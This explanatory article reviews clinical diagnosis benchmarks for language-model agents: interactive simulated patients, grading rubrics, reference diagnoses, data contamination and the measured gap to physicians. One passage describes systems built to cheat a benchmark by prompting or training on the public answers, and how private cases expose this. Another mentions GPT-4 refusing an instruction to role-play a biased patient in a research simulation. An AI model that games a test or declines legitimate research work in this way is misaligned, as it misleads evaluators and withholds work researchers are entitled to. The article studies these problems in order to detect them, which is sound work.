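# Clinical diagnosis benchmarks for language-model agents and the measured gap to physicians

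## How a diagnostic test for language-model agents works

A clinical diagnosis benchmark is a fixed set of patient cases with known answers, which researchers use to measure how often a test-taker names the right disease. Here the test-takers are language-model agents, which are language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) that take steps such as asking questions, ordering tests or using software before they answer. Many studies also give physicians the same cases and report both scores.

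By 2026 the results were mixed. In a *Nature* study by Ferber and colleagues, the agent MIRA got 87.8% of diagnoses right on emergency cases in a simulated hospital record system, while physicians got 78.1%. These figures appear in a table accompanying *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, and in every row the AI outscores physicians who worked without it. But in *PhysicianBench*, Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between doctors, and the best model fully completed 46% of them on a single attempt and succeeded on all three attempts for only 28%. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which tested models on patient conversations and hospital records together, also found the strongest models far from reliable.

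Both results can be correct, because a score depends on the test's design as well as on the model, and these tests differ in most ways even though they are all called "clinical".

### Diagnosis as a sequence

Doctors rarely have all the facts of a case at the start. A patient arrives with a complaint, and the doctor forms a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood. The doctor then asks questions, examines the patient, and orders tests, revising the list after each answer, and eventually stops gathering information and commits to a diagnosis.

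In an invented case, a 44-year-old man has had evening fevers, drenching sweats and low back pain for six weeks. His doctor's first differential might include spinal tuberculosis, lymphoma and an infected heart valve, all about equally likely. Standard blood cultures grow nothing in five days. The doctor asks about travel, and the man mentions a month with relatives abroad. She asks what he ate there, and he mentions fresh goat's cheese. Unpasteurised cheese can carry *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis, so she adds that disease to the top of her list. She feels for his spleen and finds it enlarged. She orders an antibody test for *Brucella* and asks the laboratory to keep the cultures longer. The antibody test comes back positive and the cultures eventually grow *Brucella melitensis*, so she stops investigating.

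*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) divides diagnosis into three skills: choosing the most informative next question or test, weighing its likely yield against its cost and the burden on the patient, and recognising when the evidence is good enough. Each skill can fail separately. For example, a doctor who settles on tuberculosis in the first minute may spend the visit asking about coughs and never ask what the patient has eaten. Clinicians call this error anchoring.

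Agents can also narrow their questions too early. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, instructed a questioning agent to look at its current candidate diagnoses and ask whatever would distinguish them. The agent diagnosed 34.7% of cases correctly when this instruction took effect at the second turn of the conversation, and 52.8% when it took effect at the tenth, after a stretch of broader questions. The underlying model and the cases were the same both times.

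### From exam questions to interactive tests

Early tests of medical language models had none of this. They used licensing-exam questions, which describe a patient in a paragraph and offer a few possible answers. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) puts models' accuracy on exam sets such as MedQA, a collection of US licensing questions, at about 99%, which leaves little room to measure further progress. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the best of fourteen models scored 7.7 points above an expert score of 87% on the same kind of question, though the models still trailed experts on another exam set, MedMCQA. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 benchmarks and describes a shift from testing knowledge to testing practice.

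A test cannot rank systems that all score near the maximum. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten systems 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines, and the worst got 311 right and the best 318. There is also some doubt about what high scores mean. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the questions but not the reasoning they required, and accuracy fell, in some cases by more than a third.

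An exam question also tells the test-taker what the problem is. Zhao and colleagues gave the same ten systems real laboratory reports with a little clinical context and no stated problem, so the systems had to identify what was wrong before applying any guideline. Scores dropped to between 18% and 45% of the available points. The drop is probably less serious than it looks, because the researchers caution that the two levels differ in answer format, scoring and the information supplied. Some points also required naming a supporting source, which a doctor at a bedside would seldom do.

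Researchers next used vignettes, short written cases that give the relevant findings all at once, often with no answer options. For hard vignettes, they turned to clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases, which are difficult real cases with confirmed diagnoses that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes for teaching. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes the format. Each article presents the patient, then an expert physician's reasoning through a differential diagnosis, then the follow-up tests and final diagnosis. Researchers can turn the article into a test by cutting it off before the expert's discussion.

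A complete vignette doesn't test whether a model can gather the facts, because somebody has already gathered them. In a vignette of the man with the fevers, the goat's cheese would appear in the third sentence, and a reader familiar with such cases would immediately suspect that it mattered. Nori and colleagues argue that complete cases therefore risk overstating a model's competence and hide faults such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately.

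In an interactive benchmark, the agent must ask for findings before it receives them. When Sanghvi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 4,421 cases, it correctly diagnosed 66.8% when it read the whole case and 47.1% when it had to question a simulated patient. Orchestration, meaning prompts and software that organise several model calls into a procedure, raised accuracy with the simulated patient to 57.4%.

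Bad questioning explains only part of the 20-point loss. The simulated patient answered "I don't know" whenever the case description lacked the answer, which happened often. The loss was largest on case reports from the medical literature, where GPT-4o scored 92.0% when given the full case and 60.9% when it had to ask for the information. The researchers suspect that some of those reports were in the model's training data, which would inflate the 92.0% score. On a set of ordinary free-text vignettes, the orchestrated agent scored no lower when it had to ask. Having to ask does lower scores, then, but the size of the drop varies a good deal with the cases.

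### The parts of an interactive benchmark

A test of this kind starts with a case file that holds everything known about the invented patient: the trip, the cheese, the spleen, the cultures and the antibody result. The test-taker never sees the file and gets information through an intermediary instead. In some benchmarks, this is a simulated patient, played by a language model or a trained actor, who answers questions in character. In others, it is a gatekeeper, a language model that has the whole file and releases a finding only when the test-taker properly requests it.

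The agent receives an opening line, such as "a 44-year-old man with six weeks of fever and back pain", and must ask for the rest of the case file. If it asks about travel, it learns that he spent a month abroad. If it asks for "some blood work", a strict gatekeeper refuses because the request is too vague. If it asks for blood cultures, it learns that they grew nothing in five days. It learns that he ate cheese only if it asks about food, and otherwise it has to make a diagnosis without that fact.

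In the basic set-up of Sanghvi and colleagues, the conversation ends and the agent commits to a diagnosis once it reports 95% confidence in one, or after twenty turns.

A grader compares the agent's diagnosis with the reference diagnosis, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. For example, the agent might submit "brucellosis" when the reference diagnosis is "*Brucella melitensis* infection". The grader may be a physician or a judge model, a language model that grades another model's or a physician's answer. Either way, the grader usually works from a rubric, written criteria for what earns or loses credit.

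The last part of the test is the physician arm, the doctors who attempt the same cases for comparison. They normally type their questions to the same source of information that the agents use. The researchers choose the doctors and decide whether they work open-book, with search engines and reference works, or closed-book, without them. A benchmark can also run without a physician arm, in which case it compares agents with each other and with a perfect score.

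### Accuracy and the measured gap

Diagnostic accuracy is the share of cases in which the grader marks the final diagnosis correct, so it depends on the grading standard. In Nori and colleagues' test, a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or above counts as correct.

Some studies instead let the test-taker submit a ranked list and report top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis appears among the first *k* entries. The score depends heavily on *k*. On 143 CPC cases, OpenAI's o1-preview put the correct disease first in 52% (its top-1 accuracy) and somewhere on its list in 78%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

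The measured gap is the agent's accuracy minus the physicians':

measured gap = accuracy of agent − accuracy of physician arm

The gap is measured in percentage points, and a positive gap means the agent scored higher than the physicians. For MIRA it is 87.8 − 78.1, or 9.7 points. In another study from the *Nature Medicine* table, Google's conversational system AMIE and a group of primary care physicians both questioned patient actors by text. The gap was 12 points on top-1 accuracy and 14 on top-3.

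The largest gap in this literature comes from Nori and colleagues, whose best agent scored 85.5% while physicians averaged 20%, a difference of 65.5 points. The agent in the MIRA study scored within three points of theirs but had only a modest lead, almost entirely because the physicians in that study scored 58 points higher.

The difference between the physicians' results in the two studies doesn't show that one group was more skilled, because the tests differed. The MIRA cases covered eight diagnoses and came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from one Boston academic hospital. Nori and colleagues used CPC cases, many of them rare diseases, and their physicians worked without their usual tools.

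### How one change moves the gap

The case of the man with the fevers shows how this happens. Suppose the same agent attempts it ten times and ten physicians attempt it once each. The agent asks about food in eight of its attempts, and five of the physicians ask. Every attempt that includes the question gives the correct diagnosis, brucellosis, and the rest give tuberculosis or lymphoma. The agent therefore scores 80% and the physicians 50%, a gap of 30 points. Each row below changes one part of this test but keeps the same model. All the numbers are invented.

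| Change to the test | Agent correct | Physicians correct | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | +30 |
| Everyone reads a full vignette | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | +10 |
| Physicians may use a search engine | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 |
| Grader requires the species | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | +50 |
| Top-3 accuracy replaces top-1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | +20 |

If everyone gets the full vignette, nobody has to think to ask what the man ate, and most of the agent's advantage came from asking that question. If physicians can use a search engine, three of those who missed the diagnosis look up fever, sweats and back pain, see brucellosis on a list, and go back to ask what he ate. Under top-3 scoring, three of the five physicians who guessed wrong get credit because they listed brucellosis second or third.

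The species row is the hardest to score. In seven of its eight successful runs, the agent waits for the long culture and reports *Brucella melitensis*. Three of the five successful physicians stop at the antibody test and write "brucellosis", since the treatment is normally the same for either answer. The shorter answer would probably pass under the rubric of Nori and colleagues, which allows a missing detail if management stays largely unchanged. Sanghvi and colleagues instruct their judge model to reject any answer more general than the reference, so the three physicians would fail. Both rules are defensible, but the gap on this case is 30 points under the first and 50 under the second.

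Changing the agent's set-up can shift the gap just as much. Sanghvi and colleagues report no physician scores, but if physicians had scored 55% on their cases, GPT-4o would have trailed them by about 8 points in the basic set-up and led by about 2 with orchestration. Published studies tend to differ in several parts of the test at once, so comparing their gaps gives little evidence of which agent is better.

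Liu and colleagues report no physician results for their 100 tasks, so their study doesn't measure a gap between agents and physicians. Their 46% figure compares performance with a perfect score, on work that includes placing orders and writing up plans as well as reasoning about disease. Physicians given the same records and checklist might complete 90% of the tasks, or they might complete 40%.

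## Where the cases and the correct answers come from

Benchmark builders take cases from exam questions, published teaching cases and hospital records, or have clinicians write new ones. These sources differ in which patients they over-represent and in how the reference diagnosis is determined. Sanghvi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on MeDxBench, a set of 4,421 cases that contains exam questions, journal reports and expert-curated vignettes, so a single model's performance can be compared across these sources.

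### One benchmark from five datasets

Sanghvi and colleagues began with five public datasets and kept only the items that describe a patient and have a diagnosis as the answer. They removed questions about treatment or general medical knowledge, very short descriptions, cases that need an image, and duplicates. They then deleted every explicit mention of the correct diagnosis from the case text and checked by hand that this had not removed useful evidence.

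| Dataset | Kind of case | Cases kept | GPT-4o accuracy, full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing-exam questions | 1,489 of about 12,000 | 68.6% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance-exam questions | 847 of about 194,000 | 76.3% |
| PubMed | Journal case reports curated by physicians | 988 of 988 | 92.0% |
| DiagnosisArena | Journal case reports | 897 of 915 | 31.7% |
| CRAFT-MD | Online vignettes and expert-curated cases | 200 of 200 | 65.5% |

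GPT-4o was given the complete case in every row, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 92%. The lowest and highest scores both come from sets of journal case reports, so replacing one set with the other would change the same model's score by 60 points.

Of MeDxBench's 4,113 distinct diagnoses, 2,360 are rare diseases, affecting fewer than 1 person in 2,000, and only 655 affect more than 1 in 100. The orchestrated agent diagnosed 61% of the common cases correctly and 49% of the rare ones, so it would probably have scored higher on an ordinary clinic's mix of patients.

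### Exam questions, teaching cases and written cases

To write an exam question, an examiner first picks a disease, then invents a patient who has it and supplies enough findings to make one option clearly the best. These patients tend to be textbook examples, and the reference diagnosis is the one in the answer key. Removing the options causes a small problem, because a question with one best answer out of four can have several reasonable answers without them.

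Journals, by contrast, publish real patients' cases because they are unusual or instructive. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, which builds a benchmark called CPC-Bench from 7,102 CPC cases, describes them as highly curated and biased towards rare diseases and odd presentations of common ones. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of simulated specialist panels on *New England Journal* cases, such cases also fail to reproduce the time pressure and documentation of routine care. Their advantage is that the article normally reports the biopsy, culture or operation that settled the diagnosis, which is better evidence for the correct answer than most benchmarks have.

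Lesser-known journals supply far more cases than the *New England Journal* can. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) drew on many of them, including surgery, radiology and orthopaedics journals. Language models can invent details when they rewrite a report as a test item, but physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases found few. Models trained on this collection also improved on 302 CPC cases, so a benchmark of published cases may partly measure familiarity with the way case reports are written.

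Builders can correct for the popularity of certain diseases, but the corrected mix of cases is also unusual. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, sorted recent case reports into 72 disease clusters and aimed for 20 cases from each, favouring different diseases within a cluster so that common conditions wouldn't dominate. This is a good way to find a model's weak specialties, but no clinic has that mix of patients, so an average over the 1,407 cases doesn't estimate how often a model would be right in a clinic. Wang and colleagues also left out the chapter of the international disease classification that covers symptoms and abnormal laboratory results, arguing that such cases belong under a primary disease. Doctors use that chapter when a visit ends with "chest pain" and no named cause.

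Clinicians who write cases from scratch have the most freedom. They can include mild and common illnesses that journals would not publish, and no model can have memorised a case that has never appeared anywhere. The reference diagnosis is correct by definition because the clinician decides what the patient has. But the patient has only the symptoms the clinician thought of, and those tend to be typical. In MeDxBench, the closest match to this source is CRAFT-MD, which supplies under 5% of the cases.

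*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,756 real patient cases from online medical communities, where verified physicians reply to questions about medical problems. The researchers turned each physician's reply into a grading rubric, without requiring that a test had confirmed the answer. They had a model check each piece of advice against published evidence and discarded the whole case if the evidence contradicted any of it. This removes bad answers, but it probably also removes some cases in which a doctor had good reason to depart from the guideline.

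### Hospital records and billing codes

Hospital records include patients who were not selected for having interesting cases. In *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025) drew 1,000 admissions at random from MIMIC-IV. They compared 18 models by their count, though their table lists 21 entries, including three versions of GPT-4o. The patients averaged 14.4 diagnostic codes, and one had 39.

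The reference diagnoses were the codes the hospital had recorded for billing. Each model read a patient's data, typically about 700 words, and listed the conditions it could find. A judge model then assessed whether the data could have supported each of the patient's codes. If so, the code counted as a hit when the tested model had listed it or something closely related, and as a miss otherwise. The hit rate is the share of these codes that were hits.

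Gemini 2.5 scored highest, with hits on 5,767 of 5,921 diagnoses (97.4%). But the patients had 14,403 codes in total, and the calculation excluded the other 8,482. Some of these, such as homelessness, weren't diseases. Many others were real conditions that couldn't be identified from the data, because the extract lacked past diagnoses, medication lists, physical examinations and heart tracings. Gemini's hits amount to 40% of all the codes. That figure understates its performance, since no reader could have found an irregular heartbeat without a tracing, but the 97.4% covers only the diagnoses that the judge considered possible to make from the data.

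The judge also applied that distinction differently across models. It left 5,045 diagnoses in the count for OpenAI's o4-mini and 5,921 for Gemini, although both had read the same 1,000 records. With the more lenient GPT-4 Turbo as judge, several models scored above 99%. No clinician reviewed the grading. Sarvari and Al-fagih, who work at Rhazes AI, acknowledge this and suggest that the lenient judge probably inflated the scores.

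This kind of hit rate also differs from what most benchmarks call diagnostic accuracy. It weights every code equally, so missing the reason for the admission lowers a model's score no more than missing a low potassium level. The most common hits were heart failure, anaemia and diabetes, which many of these patients would have had for years. The study also had no physician arm.

The 1,000 patients were sampled at random, but all had been admitted to one Boston hospital, so they don't represent everyone who seeks care. The sample omits people whom emergency doctors examined and sent home. Other record-based studies include an even narrower range of patients, as MIRA's did by using eight conditions. Restricting cases to clear diagnoses makes grading much easier, but it removes the patients about whom doctors disagree.

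### Answers that came later

A discharge diagnosis reflects what doctors knew at the end of a stay. The man with evening fevers would leave hospital with "brucellosis" on his record, but on the day he arrived doctors had neither the antibody result nor the positive culture. An agent that saw only that day's notes and answered "probably spinal tuberculosis, but test for *Brucella*" would get no credit for the diagnosis, though a careful doctor might well have written the same.

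*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which admission and discharge diagnoses often did not match. Some of those mismatches will be mistakes by the admitting doctor, and others will be cases like this one. A benchmark that grades early answers against late diagnoses can't distinguish the two.

CPC-Bench shows roughly how much a model's accuracy depends on the amount of case information it receives. The benchmark divides 377 case presentations into successive events, such as "at home three months before admission", and models give a new list of ten diagnoses after each one. OpenAI's o3 had the final diagnosis somewhere on its list in 27% of cases after the first event, and this figure had risen by 28 percentage points by the fifth.

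An agent given the whole record may find the answer already written in it. *EarlyDx* (2026), which anchors emergency cases to the time of admission, separates diagnoses that the record states from those that a reader has to infer. Models' recall fell sharply on the inferred diagnoses. Careful reading, which is useful in a hospital but isn't quite diagnosis, may therefore account for a good part of a high score on hospital records.

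The same thing happened with referral letters. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* also tests an agent called Dr. CaBot on letters about 72 patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people with unexplained illnesses. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 64% of these cases, but in only 31% of a subset of 26 whose letters didn't mention the diagnosis.

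CaBot's accuracy also varied with how firmly the reference diagnosis was established. The network had evaluated and diagnosed 26 of the 72 patients, and CaBot named the diagnosis in half of those cases. For the other 46, the reference was only the network's leading hypothesis from reading the records, and CaBot agreed with it 72% of the time. Agreement may have been higher in this group because the reviewers formed their hypotheses from much the same records CaBot used. The groups are small, however, and the harder patients may have ended up in the evaluated one. Benchmarks report both agreement with an expert's opinion and agreement with a confirmed diagnosis as accuracy, although the two measure different things.

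Reference answers can also be wrong. In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) note that some newer models can correct poor reference answers when they act as judges. The researchers call this both a benefit and an issue. Overruling the answer key may make the score fairer, but readers can't tell from the score which standard the judge applied.

### Patients with nothing seriously wrong

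Almost all benchmark patients have a disease to find, so benchmarks rarely test whether a model would diagnose disease in someone who has none. That error matters a great deal in practice.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and 20 of them have a certain disease. An agent diagnoses the disease in 90% of the people who have it and in 10% of those who don't. It therefore makes 18 correct diagnoses (90% of 20) and 98 false ones (10% of 980), so about 16% of its 116 diagnoses are correct. The same agent would score 90% on a benchmark made up of just the 20 people with the disease.

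Doctors call the 90% figure sensitivity and the 16% figure positive predictive value. Sensitivity can stay the same across clinics while predictive value changes with the share of visitors who are ill. At a specialist centre where 200 of 1,000 visitors had the disease, this agent would raise 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms would be right.

A benchmark that includes only ill patients can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a more cautious agent names the disease in 80% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. The benchmark would score it ten points below the first agent. At the first clinic, though, it would find 16 of the 20 ill patients and raise about 10 false alarms, so roughly 62% of its alarms would be right. Most clinics would prefer it, because it misses two more patients than the first agent but spares 88 healthy people a round of tests and worry. If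 the disease kills quickly and the tests are cheap, the first agent might be the better choice.

Sanghvi and colleagues instruct their agent never to answer "healthy" or "no illness". This is sensible when every case has a disease, but it rules out an answer that doctors give daily. Sarvari and Al-fagih considered counting false alarms but decided they couldn't do so fairly, because billing records don't list every condition a patient has. An extra diagnosis might be a real condition that the hospital never billed. They instead capped the length of each answer, which somewhat limits indiscriminate guessing.

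The choice of cases also affects the comparison with physicians. A family doctor who sees fever and back pain thinks of influenza first and is usually right, but this habit lowers the doctor's score on a set of rare diseases. Adding healthy patients might narrow the measured gap, or widen it if physicians raised more false alarms than the agent, and a benchmark made only of ill patients gives no evidence about which would happen.

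### Cases the model may have read already

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, which may include published cases and their answers. If a journal had printed the case of the man with the fevers, a model might reproduce the rest of it from the opening line. In an interactive test, even its question about cheese might come from the article, and the transcript would still look like excellent questioning.

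Sanghvi and colleagues suspect this of the PubMed reports, on which the other two models they tested, Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored about 92%. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since the DiagnosisArena cases come from journals too and all three models got only about a third of them right. The PubMed set is also easier to score on because it is the only one of the five that allows several correct diagnoses for a case, and a match with any of them counts.

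Questions can also leak from one benchmark into another. *MedPsy* (2026) describes a family of small medical models trained only on the public training portions of exam datasets. The paper also reports an audit that found MedQA training questions in the test set of MedXpertQA, a supposedly separate and harder exam, so a developer following the usual rules could train on MedQA and still see some of MedXpertQA's test questions.

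To avoid testing models on cases they saw in training, some benchmarks use cases newer than the training data. Wang and colleagues took their reports from the first half of 2025 and plan to replace the cases twice a year, because any fixed set eventually ends up in training data. In a pilot study with cases of different ages, GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points lower on those published after its training data ended. Yan and colleagues made a similar comparison with 38 models, and 84% of them scored lower on newer cases. On CPC-Bench, however, performance was similar on newer and older cases.

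A model may score lower on newer cases because its medical knowledge is out of date, even if it hadn't memorised the older ones. A 2025 case may depend on a drug or guideline missing from the model's training data. Yan and colleagues found that letting models look up current material recovered much of the loss. Looking up a guideline wouldn't restore a memorised answer, so outdated knowledge probably caused most of the drop in their data.

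The other defence is to keep some cases secret. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent of their 304 cases while they built their agent. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark, keeps 70% of its cases private and tested whether this would expose cheating, using one system with the expert recommendations for the public cases in its prompt and another trained on those cases. Both performed almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly differently on the private ones, so a large difference between scores on the two sets is a good warning sign. If the private cases come from published articles, they are less useful for detecting cheating by a model that was trained on those articles.

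Hospital records are harder to find on the web, but text derived from MIMIC circulates widely. *EarlyDx* cut radiology reports in half and asked models to continue them, then compared the continuations with the real endings and with unrelated reports. Two commercial models reproduced a few short runs of words, the longest being twelve tokens (words or parts of words). Standard radiology phrasing could explain these matches, so they are weak evidence of memorisation, but the test doesn't rule out that the models had seen the reports before.

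Agents with search tools can look up a case they haven't memorised. CaBot searches a database of clinical abstracts that includes some of the *New England Journal* cases, so its developers had to block the entry for each case under test. In *AI Consilium*, the simulated panel received the article's title and identifying number before it began, and the researchers say they can't separate memory from reasoning in their results.

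Researchers who compared old and new cases directly have found differences ranging from almost nothing to about ten points. A ten-point difference is as large as MIRA's whole lead over its physicians, though the MIRA cases come from hospital records, where the evidence of memorisation is weaker. It is far too small to explain the 65.5-point gap between agent and physicians in the study by Nori and colleagues.

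## Simulated patients and how they change the score

Many benchmark builders use a language model as the simulated patient because it can play hundreds of patients at little cost. Others hire trained actors. Either way, the patient's behaviour affects the score. For example, almost any agent will correctly diagnose a man with fevers if he mentions goat's cheese in his first sentence, but few will if he mentions it only when asked specifically about dairy products.

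### How a model plays a patient

Researchers start by dividing up the case file. For *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 sort each case into labelled fields, then checked the result by hand. The model that plays the patient receives the symptoms and medical history, but not the diagnosis. A separate agent receives the examination findings and test results. The model playing the man with the fevers would therefore be told what he ate abroad, but not that his spleen is enlarged.

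The researchers then write a prompt, the instructions the model reads before the conversation. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) adapted theirs from earlier work on simulated medical conversations. The model must play a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday words, keep messages short and stay in character. The prompt also includes a threat: "Do not generate any new symptoms or knowledge, otherwise you will be penalized."

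Some developers give the simulated patient a personality. In AgentClinic, an extra instruction can make the patient distrust the doctor, or believe after some internet research that he has cancer. Specialist Language Courses' *AI standardized patients* describes a system for training students, built at Zhejiang University and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, that splits the patient's role among five agents. One manages personality and mood, and another looks up facts in the case file. The other three interpret the student's question, write the reply and check it for consistency before the student sees it.

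The prompt also needs a rule for questions that the file doesn't answer. Suppose the doctor asks the man with the fevers whether he keeps animals, and the file doesn't mention any. The simulated patient in Sanghvi and colleagues' benchmark would reply that he doesn't know, which is implausible and uses up one of the doctor's turns. If he says no, he gives the doctor evidence against a disease that people catch from livestock, though the file contains no such evidence. If he makes up some livestock, he almost gives away the diagnosis.

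Other benchmark designers avoid "I don't know" answers. The gatekeeper in Nori and colleagues' test makes up findings that fit the case. In the MIRA study, the patient agent's answers match the histories in real clinical notes, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This reduces invention, but presumably limits the patient agent to what a doctor chose to record.

### What goes wrong

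AgentClinic withholds the diagnosis from the model playing the patient, because the model might otherwise reveal it. Whoever wrote the case file usually knew the diagnosis and chose the facts accordingly, so the file can still give it away. If the doctor asks "anything else?" and the patient model recites the rest of its file, the doctor gets a list of clues with most of the irrelevant detail already removed. Bean and colleagues added irrelevant facts about lifestyle and past health to each scenario so that people would have to work out what mattered.

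Clinicians write case files in clinical language, and a model playing the patient may repeat it. A patient who reports "nocturnal diaphoresis" instead of waking up soaked has already identified the symptom, which is part of the doctor's job. Patients who struggle to express themselves lower the score. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested Google's AMIE on model-played patients with a range of personalities. Most of them did not make its diagnoses worse, but low English literacy did.

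An invented fact can do more harm than a missing one. If a simulated patient falsely says he has been coughing up blood, a good doctor will pursue tuberculosis, and the grader will mark the doctor wrong for reasoning sensibly from a false answer. The agents that supply test results can also leave some out. Clinicians who read AgentClinic's dialogues noticed that its measurement agent sometimes returned only part of a blood count, and one complained that it had omitted the levels of two clotting factors. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest a database could supply such results with fewer errors than a language model.

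Excessive helpfulness is harder to spot because the conversation reads well. By default, a model-played patient answers every question, without the embarrassment, hurry or fear of a diagnosis that can make real patients hold back. In one AgentClinic dialogue, the doctor asks about recent infections such as a cold or flu, and the patient, played by GPT-4, reports several colds and adds a stomach bug. Some real patients would also mention the stomach bug, but others would report only the colds. By contrast, GPT-3.5, an older model, more often repeated the doctor's question back without adding anything.

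### AgentClinic

Schmidgall and colleagues released the first version of *AgentClinic* as a preprint in 2024 and published the full study in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026. The benchmark uses four language-model agents. The doctor agent, which is the one being tested, starts with a brief objective, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain and palpitations. It has 20 turns and can use each one to ask the patient agent a question or to request examination findings or test results from the measurement agent. After the last turn, it must give a diagnosis. The moderator agent, which is the judge model, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether this diagnosis and the reference diagnosis are the same disease.

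The main set has 215 cases adapted from US licensing-exam questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 62.1%, while GPT-4 scored 51.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 4.5%. In the worst case, a model's accuracy fell to less than a tenth of what it was on the original multiple-choice questions. Exam scores only weakly predicted scores in dialogue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored highest on cases from MIMIC-IV, at 42.9%.

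Three physicians worked under the same rules and averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. Claude's lead of about eight points is therefore far too small to show that it was better than doctors in general.

The dialogue removes the answer options as well as the facts, so the drop in score from exam to dialogue has more than one cause. To see how much information went missing, Schmidgall and colleagues read a sample of GPT-4's dialogues and counted how many of the relevant facts in the exam question the doctor agent had obtained. It obtained 67% on average, 72% in the cases it got right and 63% in those it got wrong. The difference is small but in the expected direction. However, the count gives every fact the same weight, and a diagnosis can depend on a single missing fact, such as the patient having eaten goat's cheese.

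The researchers also changed one part of the simulation at a time while GPT-4 continued to play the doctor.

| Set-up | GPT-4's accuracy as doctor |
|---|---|
| Standard: GPT-4 as patient, 20 turns | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 as patient | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x7B as patient | 46% |
| Patient with a cognitive bias | 48% |
| Patient with an implicit bias | 51.3% |
| 10 turns | 25% |
| 15 turns | 38% |
| 30 turns | 43% |

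With 215 cases, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The four- and six-point differences between patient models could be partly due to chance, though using the same cases in every row reduces the noise somewhat. The turn limit clearly affects the score. With ten turns, the doctor agent sometimes gave no diagnosis. The lower score with 30 turns probably reflects GPT-4's trouble with long transcripts, so newer models may not show the same drop.

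Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that a doctor agent might also do better when the same model plays the patient, because language models can recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it. When GPT-3.5 played the doctor, it scored 37% with a GPT-3.5 patient and 38% with a GPT-4 patient, although GPT-4 gave fuller answers. The similar scores could mean that matching models helped, or that GPT-3.5 was too weak a doctor to use the extra detail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat GPT-4 when GPT-4 played the patient, so any advantage from matching wasn't enough to put GPT-4 ahead.

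#### Biased patients and biased doctors

The researchers could write any of 23 biases into the instructions for the doctor or the patient. Some were cognitive biases, such as a doctor's tendency to keep thinking of a recent patient with similar symptoms. Others were implicit biases about traits such as race, gender and education. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average and by four at most. Mixtral's fell further, from 37% to 29%, when the doctor had a cognitive bias. In those dialogues, Mixtral often settled on the recent patient's diagnosis and ignored symptoms that came up later.

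GPT-4's small drops in score are weak evidence that it copes with difficult patients, because it sometimes refused to play one. In the gender-bias runs, it openly refused the instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may simulate a biased human poorly and think Mixtral might do better.

After each conversation, the patient agent also rated the doctor from 1 to 10. Patients who had already diagnosed themselves reported 4.7 points less confidence in the doctor than unbiased patients did, although the doctor's accuracy hardly changed. The conversation could have lowered their confidence, or the model may only have been following the biased instruction, which was still in force when it gave the rating.

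#### Other languages and a notebook

The benchmark also has cases in seven languages. GPT-4 scored 40% in English and 11% in Chinese, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 48% across all seven. Native speakers corrected the translated cases, but they weren't required to have medical training. A low score in Chinese could come from a doctor agent that asks poor questions or from a patient agent that answers them badly, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

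In another experiment, the doctor agent kept a notebook of lessons that it carried from one patient to the next. With the notebook, Llama 3 70B's score rose 19.7 points to 41.1%, while GPT-3.5 did worse with every tool it tried. The agent recorded a lesson only after the system had confirmed its diagnosis against the answer key, whereas practicing doctors often never learn whether they were right.

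#### Newer models

AgentClinic's 2026 journal version tests models from 2023 and 2024, so its scores are mainly of historical interest. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) tested later agent systems on AgentClinic's 120 image cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and reports 29.2% accuracy, below the 37.2% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored on those cases when it saw the image at the start. The newer systems may not have been worse at diagnosis, because the supporting agents had also changed. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, served as the patient, measurement agent and moderator in the tests of the newer systems.

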